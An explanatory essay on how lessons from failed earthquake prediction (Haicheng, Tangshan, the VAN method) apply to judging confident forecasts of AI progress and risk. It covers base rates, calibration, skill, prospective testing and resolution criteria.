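# What failed earthquake prediction teaches about judging confident AI forecasts

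## Predictions, forecasts and how they are judged

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) often state in public what it will be able to do by a given year. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. By AGI he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. People who have to plan around such a claim cannot wait three years to learn whether it was right, so they need a way to judge it now.

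Seismology, the study of earthquakes, can help here because seismologists have faced this problem for decades. In the 1970s many of them expected a practical method of earthquake prediction soon. Most of the confident predictions that followed failed, were impossible to check, or did no better than chance. In 1999 the journal *Nature* ran a seven-week debate on whether reliable prediction of individual earthquakes was a realistic goal. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026) describes how the argument then shifted from whether anyone can predict earthquakes to how much anyone can know about them in advance. Over this period seismologists developed strict rules for stating and testing claims about the future.

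Those rules may also apply to AI forecasts. But the failure of earthquake prediction is not enough reason to expect bold claims about AI to fail, because recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who had dismissed every bold claim about AI because earthquake prediction failed would have done badly over those 18 months.

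### Predictions, forecasts and early warnings

*Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011) strictly separates predictions from forecasts, two words that mean the same thing in everyday speech. The report is by the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, a panel of geoscientists from nine countries that the Italian government appointed after an earthquake destroyed much of L'Aquila in 2009. In the commission's usage, a prediction is a flat statement that an earthquake will or will not occur in a given region, time window and magnitude range. A forecast gives a probability, above zero and below one, that such an earthquake will occur. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of each. The example prediction is that a magnitude 6.5 earthquake will strike San Francisco at 10:30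 on a given June morning, and the example forecast is a 30% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or larger in the Los Angeles region within ten years.

Someone who predicts an earthquake declares an alarm, which is a place and period in which the earthquake is supposed to happen. If none happens, it was a false alarm. An earthquake outside every alarm is a missed event, which the commission calls a failure to predict. The commission also defines an anti-alarm, a statement that no earthquake will happen in some place and period. Anti-alarms are as definite as alarms and can fail just as badly, even though they sound cautious. Public argument about AI is full of anti-alarms, such as "No AI system will do this before 2030."

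The US Geological Survey (USGS) issued a real forecast after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on July 29, 2025. It put the chances of aftershocks over a week at 2% for magnitude 8 or above, 24% for magnitude 7 or above, and 96% for magnitude 6 or above. Judging whether a figure like 24% was right requires scoring many such forecasts together, because one week of earthquakes is too little evidence.

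The public often confuses early warning with prediction and forecasting, but it is neither. USGS explains in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* that an early warning goes out only after an earthquake has started. Instruments near the rupture detect it, and a message travels ahead of the shaking, giving people farther away seconds to tens of seconds to take cover. The warning relies on knowing how fast waves move through rock, not on knowing beforehand that an earthquake will happen.

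Writers on AI use "forecast" more loosely than seismologists do, applying it also to dated claims without a stated probability, such as the one from Hassabis.

### How earthquakes behave

Most damaging earthquakes happen on existing faults, which are fractures where past earthquakes have weakened the rock. The slow movement of the Earth's plates builds up stress on a fault over decades or centuries until it ruptures. The rupture begins on a small patch and spreads across the fault within seconds or minutes. Seismologists can measure the buildup of stress fairly well, but they cannot tell when a particular patch will give way or how far the rupture will spread.

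They do know how often earthquakes of each size occur. In a large enough region over a long enough time, the counts follow the Gutenberg-Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes above magnitude M, a sets the overall level of activity, and b is usually close to 1. When b is 1, each increase of one magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. Magnitude 6 is four steps above magnitude 2, so an active fault system produces about 10,000 magnitude-2 earthquakes for every magnitude-6. Large earthquakes are too rare to count directly in most places, so the law is useful because it lets small ones help show how often to expect them. It holds only up to a maximum magnitude, because faults are finite, and it doesn't predict when a particular earthquake will happen.

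Dates come in, a little, through clustering. Almost every large earthquake sets off aftershocks. Larger earthquakes set off many more of them, and their rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so the tenth day brings about a tenth as many as the first. Aftershocks have aftershocks of their own. The standard statistical model, known as ETAS (for Epidemic Type Aftershock Sequence), puts all this into one expression for the expected rate of earthquakes at time t:

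λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ)

The term μ is the steady background rate. Each earlier earthquake i adds a contribution that grows with its magnitude mᵢ, through κ, and fades with the time since it struck, through g. In the standard version, the size of each new earthquake doesn't depend on earlier earthquakes and follows the Gutenberg-Richter law. After any earthquake, the chance of another one nearby rises for a while. The next one will probably be small, but occasionally it will be larger than the one that triggered it.

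When a larger earthquake follows nearby, seismologists call the earlier one a foreshock, a label they can use only afterwards. Nine days before the Kamchatka earthquake, a magnitude 7.4 struck about 60 kilometres away. Eos, in *Magnitude 8.8 Earthquake Strikes Western Pacific*, described it as a likely foreshock after the larger one struck. Until then it was a big earthquake with aftershocks, like many others. The USGS estimates that about 5% of earthquakes worldwide are followed within a week by a larger one nearby, so someone who raised an alarm after every earthquake would be wrong about 19 times in 20. Some researchers still look for features that would distinguish foreshocks in advance, such as a drop in the b-value, but Zhuang and Sornette regard the predictive value of such features as highly controversial. In July 2026 they summarised the field by saying that earthquakes resist yes-or-no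 prediction but are not fully random.

### Base rates, calibration and skill

If it rains on 30% of April days in a town, then 30% is the base rate, which is how often the event happens overall. A resident who says "30% chance of rain" every April morning without looking at the sky is giving a reference forecast, the simple forecast that any more sophisticated method has to beat.

The resident will also be well calibrated. Calibration, which the commission calls reliability, is how closely stated probabilities match what happens. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. But the resident's forecast isn't useful, because it has no skill. Skill is how much better a forecast scores than the reference forecast. A neighbour who says 80% before most wet days and 10% before most dry days has skill.

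Anyone can make a correct earthquake prediction by choosing a wide enough window or a low enough magnitude, and people have long mistaken this kind of success for skill. The commission gives the example of a prediction that an earthquake above magnitude 4 will strike somewhere in Italy during the next year. This prediction is almost certain to come true, but it shows no skill because the ordinary rate of Italian earthquakes already puts the probability close to one.

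A forecaster can also fake skill by choosing a weak reference forecast. Earthquakes cluster, so a method that only predicts more earthquakes where some have just occurred will easily beat a reference that places them at random in space and time. Such a method adds nothing to ETAS, which already models this clustering, so seismologists now generally treat ETAS as the forecast to beat.

AI methods for forecasting earthquakes have had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues describe a neural network with 13,000 adjustable parameters that forecast where aftershocks would occur and was published in *Nature*. Two other researchers then matched its results with a two-parameter model. The network's score was respectable, but it had not been tested against a simple model. Of the 141 papers Zhang and colleagues surveyed that used AI to forecast earthquakes, only about two-thirds compared the new method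 with any baseline, and most of those baselines were weak.

A fair comparison also depends on which events the forecaster already knew about. A retrospective test uses past events that the forecaster knew about when building or tuning the method. A prospective test uses events that happen after the forecast and the scoring rule are fixed. A betting system that would have won money on last season's football matches has passed a retrospective test, and next season's matches would provide a prospective one. Seismologists also use a compromise they call pseudo-prospective testing, in which the researcher fits the model to data up to some past date and tests it on what came later. This is quicker than a prospective test, but the researcher usually knows what came later, and that knowledge can influence the choice of model even when the researcher is honest. Retrospective tests can rule out bad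 methods, but only prospective tests can establish that a method is good, and for large earthquakes they can take decades.

A prospective test also needs resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. Earthquake predictions need them even though instruments record earthquakes. Seismologists first put the L'Aquila earthquake at 5.8 on the local magnitude scale and 6.3 on the moment magnitude scale, so a prediction of "magnitude 6 or above" would have come true only on the moment magnitude scale.

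### What an alarm leaves out

A forecaster can turn a forecast, which is a probability, into a prediction, which is a yes or a no, by declaring an alarm whenever the probability passes a threshold. This works well when probabilities swing between 5% and 95%, but the probabilities of large earthquakes do not vary that much. The commission gives the example of a long-term forecast of 0.01% for some small area and period, which rises to 1% after a burst of small earthquakes. The probability gain, the current probability divided by the long-run one, is 100, but there is still a 99% chance that no large earthquake will happen.

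Take those two figures as daily chances in an imaginary town, with 10,000 quiet days at 0.01% and 100 days at 1%, about 28 years in all. On average each group of days brings one large earthquake. Suppose the probabilities are exactly right. These are the town's options:

| Rule for declaring an alarm | Days under alarm | Alarm days with no earthquake | Earthquakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only above 1% | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
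| At 1% or more | 100 | 99 | 1 of 2 |
| Every day | 10,100 | 10,098 | 0 of 2 |

Changing the threshold would not help the town. As the commission observes, when the probability is always low, at least one of the two error rates will be high under any rule. The forecast in this example is perfect by construction, so the problem comes from requiring a yes-or-no answer.

Converting a probability into an alarm also discards the probability, and people who hear only the alarm cannot recover it. They need it because some precautions are more disruptive than others. A family might sleep in the car for a night at a 1% risk, while a hospital director would want a much higher figure before moving patients. When they hear only an alarm, whoever issued it has already decided for both of them how much risk justifies acting. A flat statement that AGI will arrive by 2029 has the same defect, since the listener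 cannot tell whether the speaker would put the probability at 55% or 95%.

### Capability forecasts and risk forecasts

How well an AI forecast can be tested depends partly on what it is about. A capability forecast concerns what AI systems will be able to do by some date. In September 2026 Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, held to a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 that relayed the *Financial Times*. This forecast has a date and a probability, but people disagree about what counts as AGI. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Legg disagreed. DeepMind defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. OpenAI defines it as a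 system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, and Legg doubted that Astra met even that definition. Written resolution criteria would let others score the forecast.

A risk forecast gives the chance that AI will cause a stated harm. Also in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported both this estimate and Hubinger's view that current risks are low. The two statements are compatible because one is about present systems and the other is about ten years of further development.

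Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that such a number sounds more authoritative than it is. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, so there is no base rate, and no field has a record of predicting one, so there are no past forecasts on which to check calibration. Seismologists who lack data on large earthquakes can estimate their frequency from small ones with the Gutenberg-Richter law, but nobody has established a comparable law relating small AI accidents to human extinction. Gold is right about all of this, though it does not follow that the true chance is small. A missing base rate undermines a confident 0.1% as much as a confident 10%. Time will not settle the matter as it settles a capability forecast. If humanity survives to 2036, that will not show Hubinger's figure to be wrong, because a forecast a little above 10% still gives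 survival a chance of almost 90%.

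## The Haicheng success and the Tangshan miss

### Dilatancy and the promise of prediction

In the early 1970s seismologists had a physical theory of why earthquakes should have warning signs. The theory began with Soviet fieldwork. After an earthquake in the Garm region killed 12,000 people in 1949, Soviet scientists set up a long-running expedition there. Every earthquake sends out P waves, which compress the rock, and slower S waves, which shear it. In 1971 the scientists announced that the gap between the two waves' arrival times shrank for days, weeks or months, then returned to normal shortly before an earthquake struck.

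An explanation was already available. In the 1960s, William Brace's team at MIT put rock under great pressure and found that it fills with tiny cracks and expands before it breaks, which they called dilatancy. Time magazine described the resulting theory in its cover story of September 1, 1975. According to the theory, open cracks slow the P waves and temporarily strengthen the rock, which delays the earthquake. Groundwater then seeps into the cracks, and the wave speed recovers, but the water weakens the rock until it breaks. In principle, scientists could use this to predict an earthquake's place, size and time. The abnormal readings marked the place, and the longer they lasted, the larger the earthquake would be. Once the readings returned to normal, the earthquake was due in about a tenth of the time they had been abnormal, so 70 abnormal days meant about a week's notice.

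Yash Aggarwal, a doctoral student at Columbia University, tried the method at Blue Mountain Lake in upstate New York, where tiny earthquakes are frequent. *Spatial and temporal variations in ts/tp and in P wave residuals* (Aggarwal, Sykes and colleagues, 1975) reports that the ratio of S-wave to P-wave travel time fell from 1.73 on July 30, 1973 to about 1.5 over the next two or three days. On August 1 Aggarwal predicted an earthquake of magnitude 2.5 to 3, and one of about 2.6 came two days later. That November James Whitcomb of Caltech predicted an earthquake near Riverside, California, within three months, and one came on January 30, 1974.

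Neither success was strong evidence. An earthquake of magnitude 2.6 is harmless, and during an active swarm another small one is likely soon. Small earthquakes are also common in southern California, and three months is a long time to allow for one. But the USGS, in *Earthquake prediction; new studies yield promising results* (1974), credited the Columbia team with getting the time, place and magnitude right, and Time reported that scientists were "on the verge" of predicting earthquakes.

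In 1976 a panel of leading scientists also declared unanimously, in the National Academies' *Recommendations*, that effective earthquake prediction was achievable. The panel thought that reliable predictions might be routine within ten years in areas with enough instruments, though very large earthquakes might be harder to predict. In the *Introduction* to the same report, it conceded that every successful prediction it had been able to evaluate fully was of a small earthquake. It also acknowledged many failures and false alarms, but gave no number.

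Some studies were already failing to find the effect. Most of the early studies had used small earthquakes as the source of the waves, and researchers have to estimate where and when each of those began. A quarry blast is a better source because its position is known and it can be repeated. *Earthquake-Prediction Research in the United States*, Toksoz's appendix to the panel's report, described Californian studies using earthquakes and blasts that found no change in wave speed before several earthquakes. It also listed questions that nobody had yet answered, including whether the wave speed sometimes changed with no earthquake afterwards (a false alarm) and whether some earthquakes came with no change (a missed event). The public promises were made before anyone had answered these questions.

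The evidence went against the theory. Further studies with quarry blasts found no velocity variation. A 1976 prediction of a magnitude 5.5 to 6.5 earthquake near Los Angeles, based on the same kind of reading, failed. Researchers who re-examined two Californian cases attributed the reported changes to other causes, including the selection of data after the event. Reports of significant velocity changes stopped around 1980. The laboratory results were real, but whole regions of crust did not behave like small samples of rock.

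### The evacuation at Haicheng

For a few years, the optimists had a much better example than Blue Mountain Lake. On February 4, 1975, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck near Haicheng, in Liaoning province, north-eastern China, hours after officials warned people to expect it. The New Zealand seismologist R. D. Adams, who believed he was the first foreign seismologist to reach the area, spent two days there that September. *The Haicheng, China, Earthquake of 4 February, 1975* (Adams, 1976) is subtitled "The first successfully predicted major earthquake".

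Adams described a series of warnings rather than a single prediction. Peng Funan, in *The success of the prediction of Haicheng earthquake* (2008), gave a participant's account, having worked at the time in an earthquake office in the same province. Together they give this list:

| Warning | What officials expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Magnitude 5 to 6 in an area including Beijing, Tianjin and the northern Bohai Sea, in 1974 or 1975 | Magnitude 7.3 at Haicheng |
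| December 20, 1974 | Up to magnitude 5 | Magnitude 4.8 near Liaoyang two days later |
| Around the same date | An earthquake near Yingkou; people left their homes for two days | Nothing |
| January 28, 1975 | A large earthquake soon, with warnings as far apart as Dalian and Dandong | Haicheng, a week later |
| February 4, 1975, 2 p.m. | An earthquake in Yingkou and Haicheng counties within two days | Magnitude 7.3 at 7:36 p.m. |

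The earlier warnings are hard to score. Adams heard that in June 1974 the State Seismological Bureau had settled on southern Liaoning and a magnitude of about 6. The passages Peng Funan quotes from the bureau's report cover a far larger area, and they also mention a magnitude 7 earthquake that most seismologists expected somewhere in North China. The December earthquake fitted the December warning, but officials judged it too small to be the one they expected and kept waiting. They were right, but this practice allows an alarm to stay open until a large enough earthquake happens.

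The ground was tilting, water levels in wells had changed, and some 10,000 part-time observers were reporting odd electrical readings and unusual animal behavior. These reports came from all over Liaoning province and did not point to Haicheng. A burst of small earthquakes narrowed the place and the date. A station near Yingkou recorded the first, of magnitude 0.4, on February 1. More followed on February 3, with a sharp increase that evening, and the largest, of magnitude 4.7, struck at 7:51 the next morning.

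At 10:30 that morning, according to Peng Funan, the provincial government telephoned an order to the whole province. The order's instructions were passed on at a 2 p.m. meeting in Haicheng, and included halting some chemical plants, watching the reservoirs and moving people out of dangerous buildings. A Chinese account that Time reprinted describes one commune of 2,000 people, where loudspeaker announcements at 6 p.m. told everyone to leave their homes and promised outdoor films. The first film had barely finished when the earthquake struck. Accounts differ even on the date, and a USGS event page, *Historic Earthquakes*, puts the evacuation order on February 3.

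The records stayed closed for almost thirty years. Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada and colleagues studied them, interviewed people involved, and published their reconstruction in 2006. They found that individual scientists had made a short-term prediction, but there was no official one, and that the foreshocks alone had triggered the final decisions. The magazine That's, in *This Day in History*, quotes their description of the process as "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgment and good luck". Yet the geology blog Highly Allochthonous, in *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (2006), relayed a news report that the same team considered the prediction legitimate. These assessments are compatible because people expected a large earthquake and acted before it came, but had no method that could give its date.

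Cao Xianqing, one of the individual scientists, ran the earthquake office in Yingkou County. According to *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors*, in Nautilus, he later admitted relying partly on the foreshocks but mostly on an old book's claim that heavy autumn rain would "surely be followed" by a winter earthquake. This conflicts with the finding that foreshocks alone were decisive, unless Cao's reasons for expecting an earthquake differed from the officials' reasons for acting. The date did not come from tilt, wells or dilatancy in either account.

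### The dead and the saved

The earthquake and its aftermath killed 2,041 people, although early reports put the toll under 300. IKCEST (2018), a UNESCO-backed data centre, attributes 1,328 of these deaths directly to the earthquake, 372 to the cold and 341 to fire. So about a third of the victims survived the shaking but died afterwards, in a freezing winter when people were living in makeshift tents.

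Nobody knows exactly how many people the evacuation saved. In *Earthquake research China*, the USGS estimated that the earthquake might ordinarily have caused 100,000 casualties. Some sources give 150,000 as the number of lives saved, but Johnson (2012) explains in *Earthquake prediction* that this figure includes injuries as well as deaths. Both figures depend on a guess about what would have happened without a warning. Wang's team pointed to other things that kept the toll down, including months of public education, the local style of building, and the hour, when most people were neither at work nor asleep. Some people may also have gone outside on their own after feeling the foreshocks. The evacuation probably still saved many thousands of people from death or injury, given that the shaking destroyed nearly every house close to the epicentre.

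### Tangshan

Less than 18 months later, at 3:42 a.m. on July 28, 1976, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake destroyed the city of Tangshan, about 400 kilometres to the south-west. It killed more than 240,000 people. China still had the same national bureau, methods and large network of observers, but this earthquake had no foreshock sequence like Haicheng's, and officials in Tangshan gave no order to evacuate. The difference between the two death tolls cannot be credited to the Haicheng warning alone, because Tangshan was a large city and its people were asleep.

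Peng Funan blames the Tangshan miss on negligence. At a meeting on earthquake prediction in Tangshan from July 12 to 21, delegates from several provinces reported anomalies. According to Peng, the chairman closed the meeting hurriedly to pursue a political career in Beijing and never warned the government. This may be true, but the charge comes from a participant with a stake in the matter, thirty years later, and it repeats the official line of 1976 against followers of the Gang of Four, the political faction that fell that autumn.

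Even if the chairman did behave that way, that would not show that the reports amounted to a warning. The signs Peng Funan lists include cracks in the ground 560 kilometres from Tangshan, four months before the earthquake. With limits that wide, some anomaly will precede almost any earthquake in northern China. Peng Funan also credits two scientists who had predicted earthquakes of about magnitude 7 at two places near Tangshan. Earthquakes of magnitude 7.1 and 6.9 did strike there, but only after the main earthquake had made large aftershocks likely.

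*Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (2020) makes a more careful case that there were warning signs. It pools nine kinds of measurement, from gravity to radon in well water, and counts the anomalies over time. The count accelerated before both earthquakes, though the Haicheng data are limited. On this view, the scientists of 1976 were confused because they looked at scattered anomalies one by one instead of adding them up. But the test is retrospective and covers only two earthquakes. To show that the count can predict earthquakes, someone would have to run it on provinces and years without a large one and see how often it accelerates there too.

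### What one success can show

The same gap weakens the case for predicting earthquakes from foreshocks. Peng and Lei (2025) report in *Physical mechanisms of earthquake nucleation and foreshocks* that many swarms in mainland China resembled Haicheng's but were not followed by a larger earthquake. Xu, Wang and colleagues (1981) compared the Haicheng foreshocks with ordinary swarms from the same area in *The Foreshock Sequence of Haicheng Earthquake and Earthquake Swarm*. Neither the timing of the small earthquakes nor the direction in which the faults slipped reliably distinguished the foreshocks from the ordinary swarms.

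When a larger earthquake does follow, it is usually only slightly larger. Peng and Lei give a 5–10% chance that a bigger earthquake will follow within a week. If sizes obey the Gutenberg-Richter law with b equal to 1, about one in 20 earthquakes bigger than the magnitude 4.7 on the morning of February 4 would reach magnitude 6, which is 1.3 units higher (10^1.3 ≈ 20). The chance of a magnitude 6 or above was therefore roughly between 1 in 400 and 1 in 200, and the chance of a magnitude 7.3 or above was between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 4,000. A dense swarm raises these odds, and so would any real skill in the earlier warnings. Still, an official who evacuated a county after every such earthquake would nearly always be wrong, and would also miss at least half of all large earthquakes, since Peng and Lei estimate that only a third to a half have foreshocks.

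Haicheng can show that a warning before a large earthquake is possible, but not how often the same approach works. Measuring that would require a list of every warning that Chinese scientists and officials issued over the period, each with its place, dates and magnitude as written at the time. The list would have to include the two-day evacuation in December 1974, as well as Tangshan and every other large earthquake that came without a warning. It would also need the ordinary rate of earthquakes in each area, to work out how many hits to expect by chance. Anyone asked to trust an AI forecaster because of one famous correct forecast should want the same kind of record.

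No such list exists, only lists of successes. In 1975 Time repeated a claim that China had accurately predicted ten earthquakes in a few years. Li and Yang (2009), in *The dawn of successful prediction of major earthquakes*, count "many" since 1949, including an earthquake in Beijing in 1990. Peng and Lei add the magnitude 7.3 Menglian earthquake of 1995, which seismologists predicted mainly from its foreshocks. These may be genuine hits, but in the three years before China tightened its rules on earthquake warnings in 1999, it had more than 30 unofficial warnings, and none were accurate.

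Even if all this is true, Haicheng's defenders have a point. Peng and Lei acknowledge the argument over whether the prediction was a true success, but note that it remains the only time a government has issued a prediction, mobilised an evacuation and greatly reduced the casualties. Leaving a house that would probably collapse in an earthquake can also be the right decision when the chance of an earthquake is only 1 in 200, even in the dangerous cold of February. Such a policy depends on people's willingness to put up with false alarms, which Adams thought was unusually high in China, where the authorities had taught the public to see prediction as its own project. People around Yingkou had already spent two days out of their houses in midwinter because of a false alarm.

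## Hits and chance in the VAN and M8 methods

Nobody kept a full list of China's earthquake warnings, but two other groups published lists of their own predictions. One, in Greece, based its predictions on electrical signals in the ground. The other, led by the Russian geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok, looked for patterns in small earthquakes. Both groups claimed more hits than chance could explain.

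### Electrical signals in Greece

The Greek method, VAN, is named after the initials of Panayiotis Varotsos, Kessar Alexopoulos and Konstantine Nomicos, three physicists at the University of Athens who announced it in 1981. They put pairs of electrodes into the ground at stations around Greece and sent the voltage readings to Athens. They theorized that rock under stress gives off brief electrical signals some time before it breaks. *Physical properties of the variations of the electric field of the Earth* (Alexopoulos and Varotsos, 1984) reports results from 18 stations, where the signals came 6 to 115 hours before each earthquake and lasted 1 to 70 minutes, whatever the earthquake's size. That year the group claimed a "one-to-one correspondence", in which a signal came before every sizeable earthquake and an earthquake followed every signal.

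A single signal with no earthquake after it would have refuted the claim in this form. The group also reported that signals at an Athens station perfectly matched earthquakes of magnitude 2.9 or more about seven hours later. The seismologist Max Wyss compared the group's list of earthquakes with the official Greek bulletin it had named as its source. The list left out 37% of the earthquakes in the bulletin, including the largest, and 40% of the earthquakes on the list were not in the bulletin. The group replied that Wyss had misunderstood.

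Deciding what counted as a signal took judgment. A chapter in *Risque, nature et société* explains that a disturbance had to match on all the parallel pairs of electrodes at a station, after corrections that the group could work out only through long experimentation. The group also learned which areas each station was sensitive to by noting which earthquakes had followed its signals. This is a reasonable way to develop a method, but outsiders could not work out the predictions from the raw recordings.

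The group sent its predictions to the Greek authorities by telegram. A typical one, from September 1, 1988, named two places, 300 kilometres north-west of Athens and 240 kilometres west of it, with magnitudes of 5.3 and 5.8. It gave no date by which the earthquakes had to happen.

### What counted as a hit

To score such a telegram, someone has to decide how late, how far away and how much larger or smaller an earthquake can be and still count. The group's publications gave several answers. Mulargia and Gasperini (1992), in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, examined the 32 predictions that the group issued between January 1987 and November 1989. They could score 29 of them. The group's own paper had used two time limits and two distances, so they tried every combination, each time allowing the magnitude to be off by 0.7 in either direction:

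| Time limit | Hits within 30 km | Hits within 120 km |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| 22 days | 4 of 29 | 28 of 29 |

All four cases use the same predictions and earthquakes, so the success rate ranges from 3% to 97% only because the rules differ.

Under the wider limits, each predicted location covers a circle with a radius of 120 kilometres. That is 45,000 square kilometres, about a third of the land area of Greece. Of the 29 predictions, 20 named two alternative places. In 1995 Varotsos reportedly filed a complaint accusing officials of negligence for not acting on a prediction, and one official answered that the prediction had covered two-thirds of the country. The magnitude limits are loose too. A prediction of magnitude 6.0 covers earthquakes from 5.3, which may do little damage, to 6.7, which releases over 100 times as much energy.

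Wide limits are honest if the predictor fixes them beforehand, because a statistician can then work out how many hits to expect by luck. But someone who chooses the limits after seeing the earthquakes can pick whichever combination gives the most hits. Varotsos, Lazaridou and Hadjicontis (1996), in *Reply to “Earthquake prediction evaluation standards applied to the VAN Method”*, denied doing this. They said that for all but three of the 29 predictions, the group had published its limits before 1987. But a group that publishes several sets of limits can still choose among them later. Mulargia and Gasperini (1996), in *Precursor candidacy and validation*, complained of "a chronic fuzziness" in the wording of the predictions and said they had never seen a clear statement of the rules.

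### How often luck is right

Suppose a region has 12 qualifying earthquakes a year, one a month on average, and they strike at random times. Someone with no special knowledge announces that one will strike within 30 days. To find the chance of success, divide the 30 days into 1,000 short intervals, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake. The chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.37. With ever shorter intervals this approaches e⁻¹, where e is about 2.718. In general, if λ is the number of earthquakes expected in the window,

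P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λ)

| Window | Earthquakes expected (λ) | Chance of a hit by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1/3 | 28% |
| 30 days | 1 | 63% |
| 60 days | 2 | 86% |
| 90 days | 3 | 95% |

Someone who makes ten separate 30-day predictions in this region has a 47% chance of getting at least seven right by luck, so seven hits out of ten do not prove that a method works.

Greece is even more active than this imaginary region. Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, counted 46 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in and around Greece over 1,065 days. That is about 1.3 every 30 days, so a prediction that one would occur somewhere in the area within 30 days would succeed 73% of the time. Naming a place lowers the chance of success, and drawing a smaller circle around that place lowers it further. A 120-kilometre circle has 16 times the area of a 30-kilometre one.

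These figures would hold if earthquakes struck at random times, but earthquakes cluster. Suppose the same 12 earthquakes a year come in four bursts of three, with each burst over in a few days. Most months are then quiet, so a 30-day alarm declared at a random moment catches a burst only about 28% of the time. But someone who waits for the first earthquake of each burst and then predicts another within 30 days will be right all four times. Four randomly timed alarms would all succeed less than 1% of the time (0.28⁴). By the usual standards this person has beaten chance, but only by using the clustering that seismologists already knew about.

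Real bursts are less regular, since many earthquakes are not followed by a sizeable one, but the advantage is still large. A fair reference forecast therefore has to include clustering, as ETAS does.

The group's best-known success shows how hard it is to separate a signal from clustering. On September 22, 1988, three weeks after the telegram about two places, a destructive earthquake struck within 10 kilometres of the western one. On September 30 the group named that place again, and a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck 7 kilometres from it on October 16. The match in location is impressive, but the second prediction came eight days after an earthquake in the same place, when anyone who knew that earthquakes cluster would have thought another one more likely than usual. Both hits also needed the 22-day limit, and the first came 21.5 days after its telegram. The second was also 0.7 above the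 predicted magnitude, the most that the rules allowed.

### The 1996 dispute

In a special section of *Geophysical Research Letters* in May 1996, the group and its critics argued over the statistical significance of these results (Geller, 1996, *Debate on evaluation of the VAN Method*). The group's main paper, *Basic principles for evaluating an earthquake prediction method* (Varotsos, Eftaxias and colleagues, 1996), cited four independent studies that had found a success rate far beyond chance.

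*Statistical evaluation of the SES predictions issued in Greece* (Hamada, 1993) reported one of the strongest results for the VAN group. It compared the group's telegrams with USGS earthquake data for January 1987 to June 1989. The group had predicted six of the 12 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, and six of its 12 predictions had come true. This was about four times the rate expected by chance, and Hamada rejected chance as the explanation with 99.8% confidence. Kagan objected that Hamada had granted the group an exception to its own rules, and that such exceptions can make a success rate arbitrarily high.

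Mulargia and Gasperini had reached the opposite conclusion in 1992, that luck could explain even 28 hits out of 29. *A review on the statistical significance of VAN predictions*, the group's defence of the method, argues that the critics' requirements would make even a perfect method look poor, and for the 28 hits this is correct. Mulargia and Gasperini estimated the number of chance matches by multiplying the number of predictions by the number of earthquakes and the share of the period that one window covers. With 29 predictions, 547 earthquakes and a 22-day window in a period of 1,065 days, this gives about 328. But 29 predictions can produce at most 29 hits, so even a perfect record would have looked like luck.

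The problem disappears for the largest earthquakes, but there were only four of magnitude 5.8 or more. Under the rules most favourable to the group, it predicted two of them, and luck would do as well 17% of the time. Mulargia and Gasperini had also simulated predictions issued at random times, always for magnitude 5.0 and the same spot at the centre of Greek earthquake activity, and these did better than the group's.

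Kagan's test was fairer. It used the updated rules from the group's 1996 paper. That paper still gave two distance limits without choosing between them, so Kagan used Hamada's 100 kilometres. Under these rules, the predictions matched seven earthquakes. Kagan then shuffled the earthquakes' dates a million times, keeping their places and magnitudes, and counted how many earthquakes the same predictions matched each time. The average was 3.26, and 3.6% of the shuffles produced seven or more. Scientists usually treat anything below 5% as significant, so VAN passed by this measure.

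Kagan argued against accepting the result because the group had adjusted its rules after seeing the data, and the rules had at least six adjustable parts, nearly as many as there were hits. In 1984, for example, the group had given 115 hours as the longest delay, but only three of the seven earthquakes struck within that time. The result also depended on the earthquake catalogue. With an American catalogue instead of the Greek one, the predictions matched six earthquakes, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

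The other reason was clustering. Kagan tried declaring an alarm after every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more, for a time and distance that grew with its size:

| Method | Alarms | Earthquakes caught | Expected by luck | Caught ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAN | 28 | 7 | 3.26 | 2.1 |
| Alarm after each earthquake | 46 | 7 | 2.20 | 3.2 |

Kagan also chose the settings for this simple rule after the fact, so it isn't a proven method either. But it needed no electrodes, had only two settings to adjust and did better than VAN. When Kagan removed aftershocks from the catalogue, VAN's result depended on the definition of an aftershock. It was still significant at 3.3% under a narrow definition, but a broader one left VAN with three hits, which chance would match 35% of the time.

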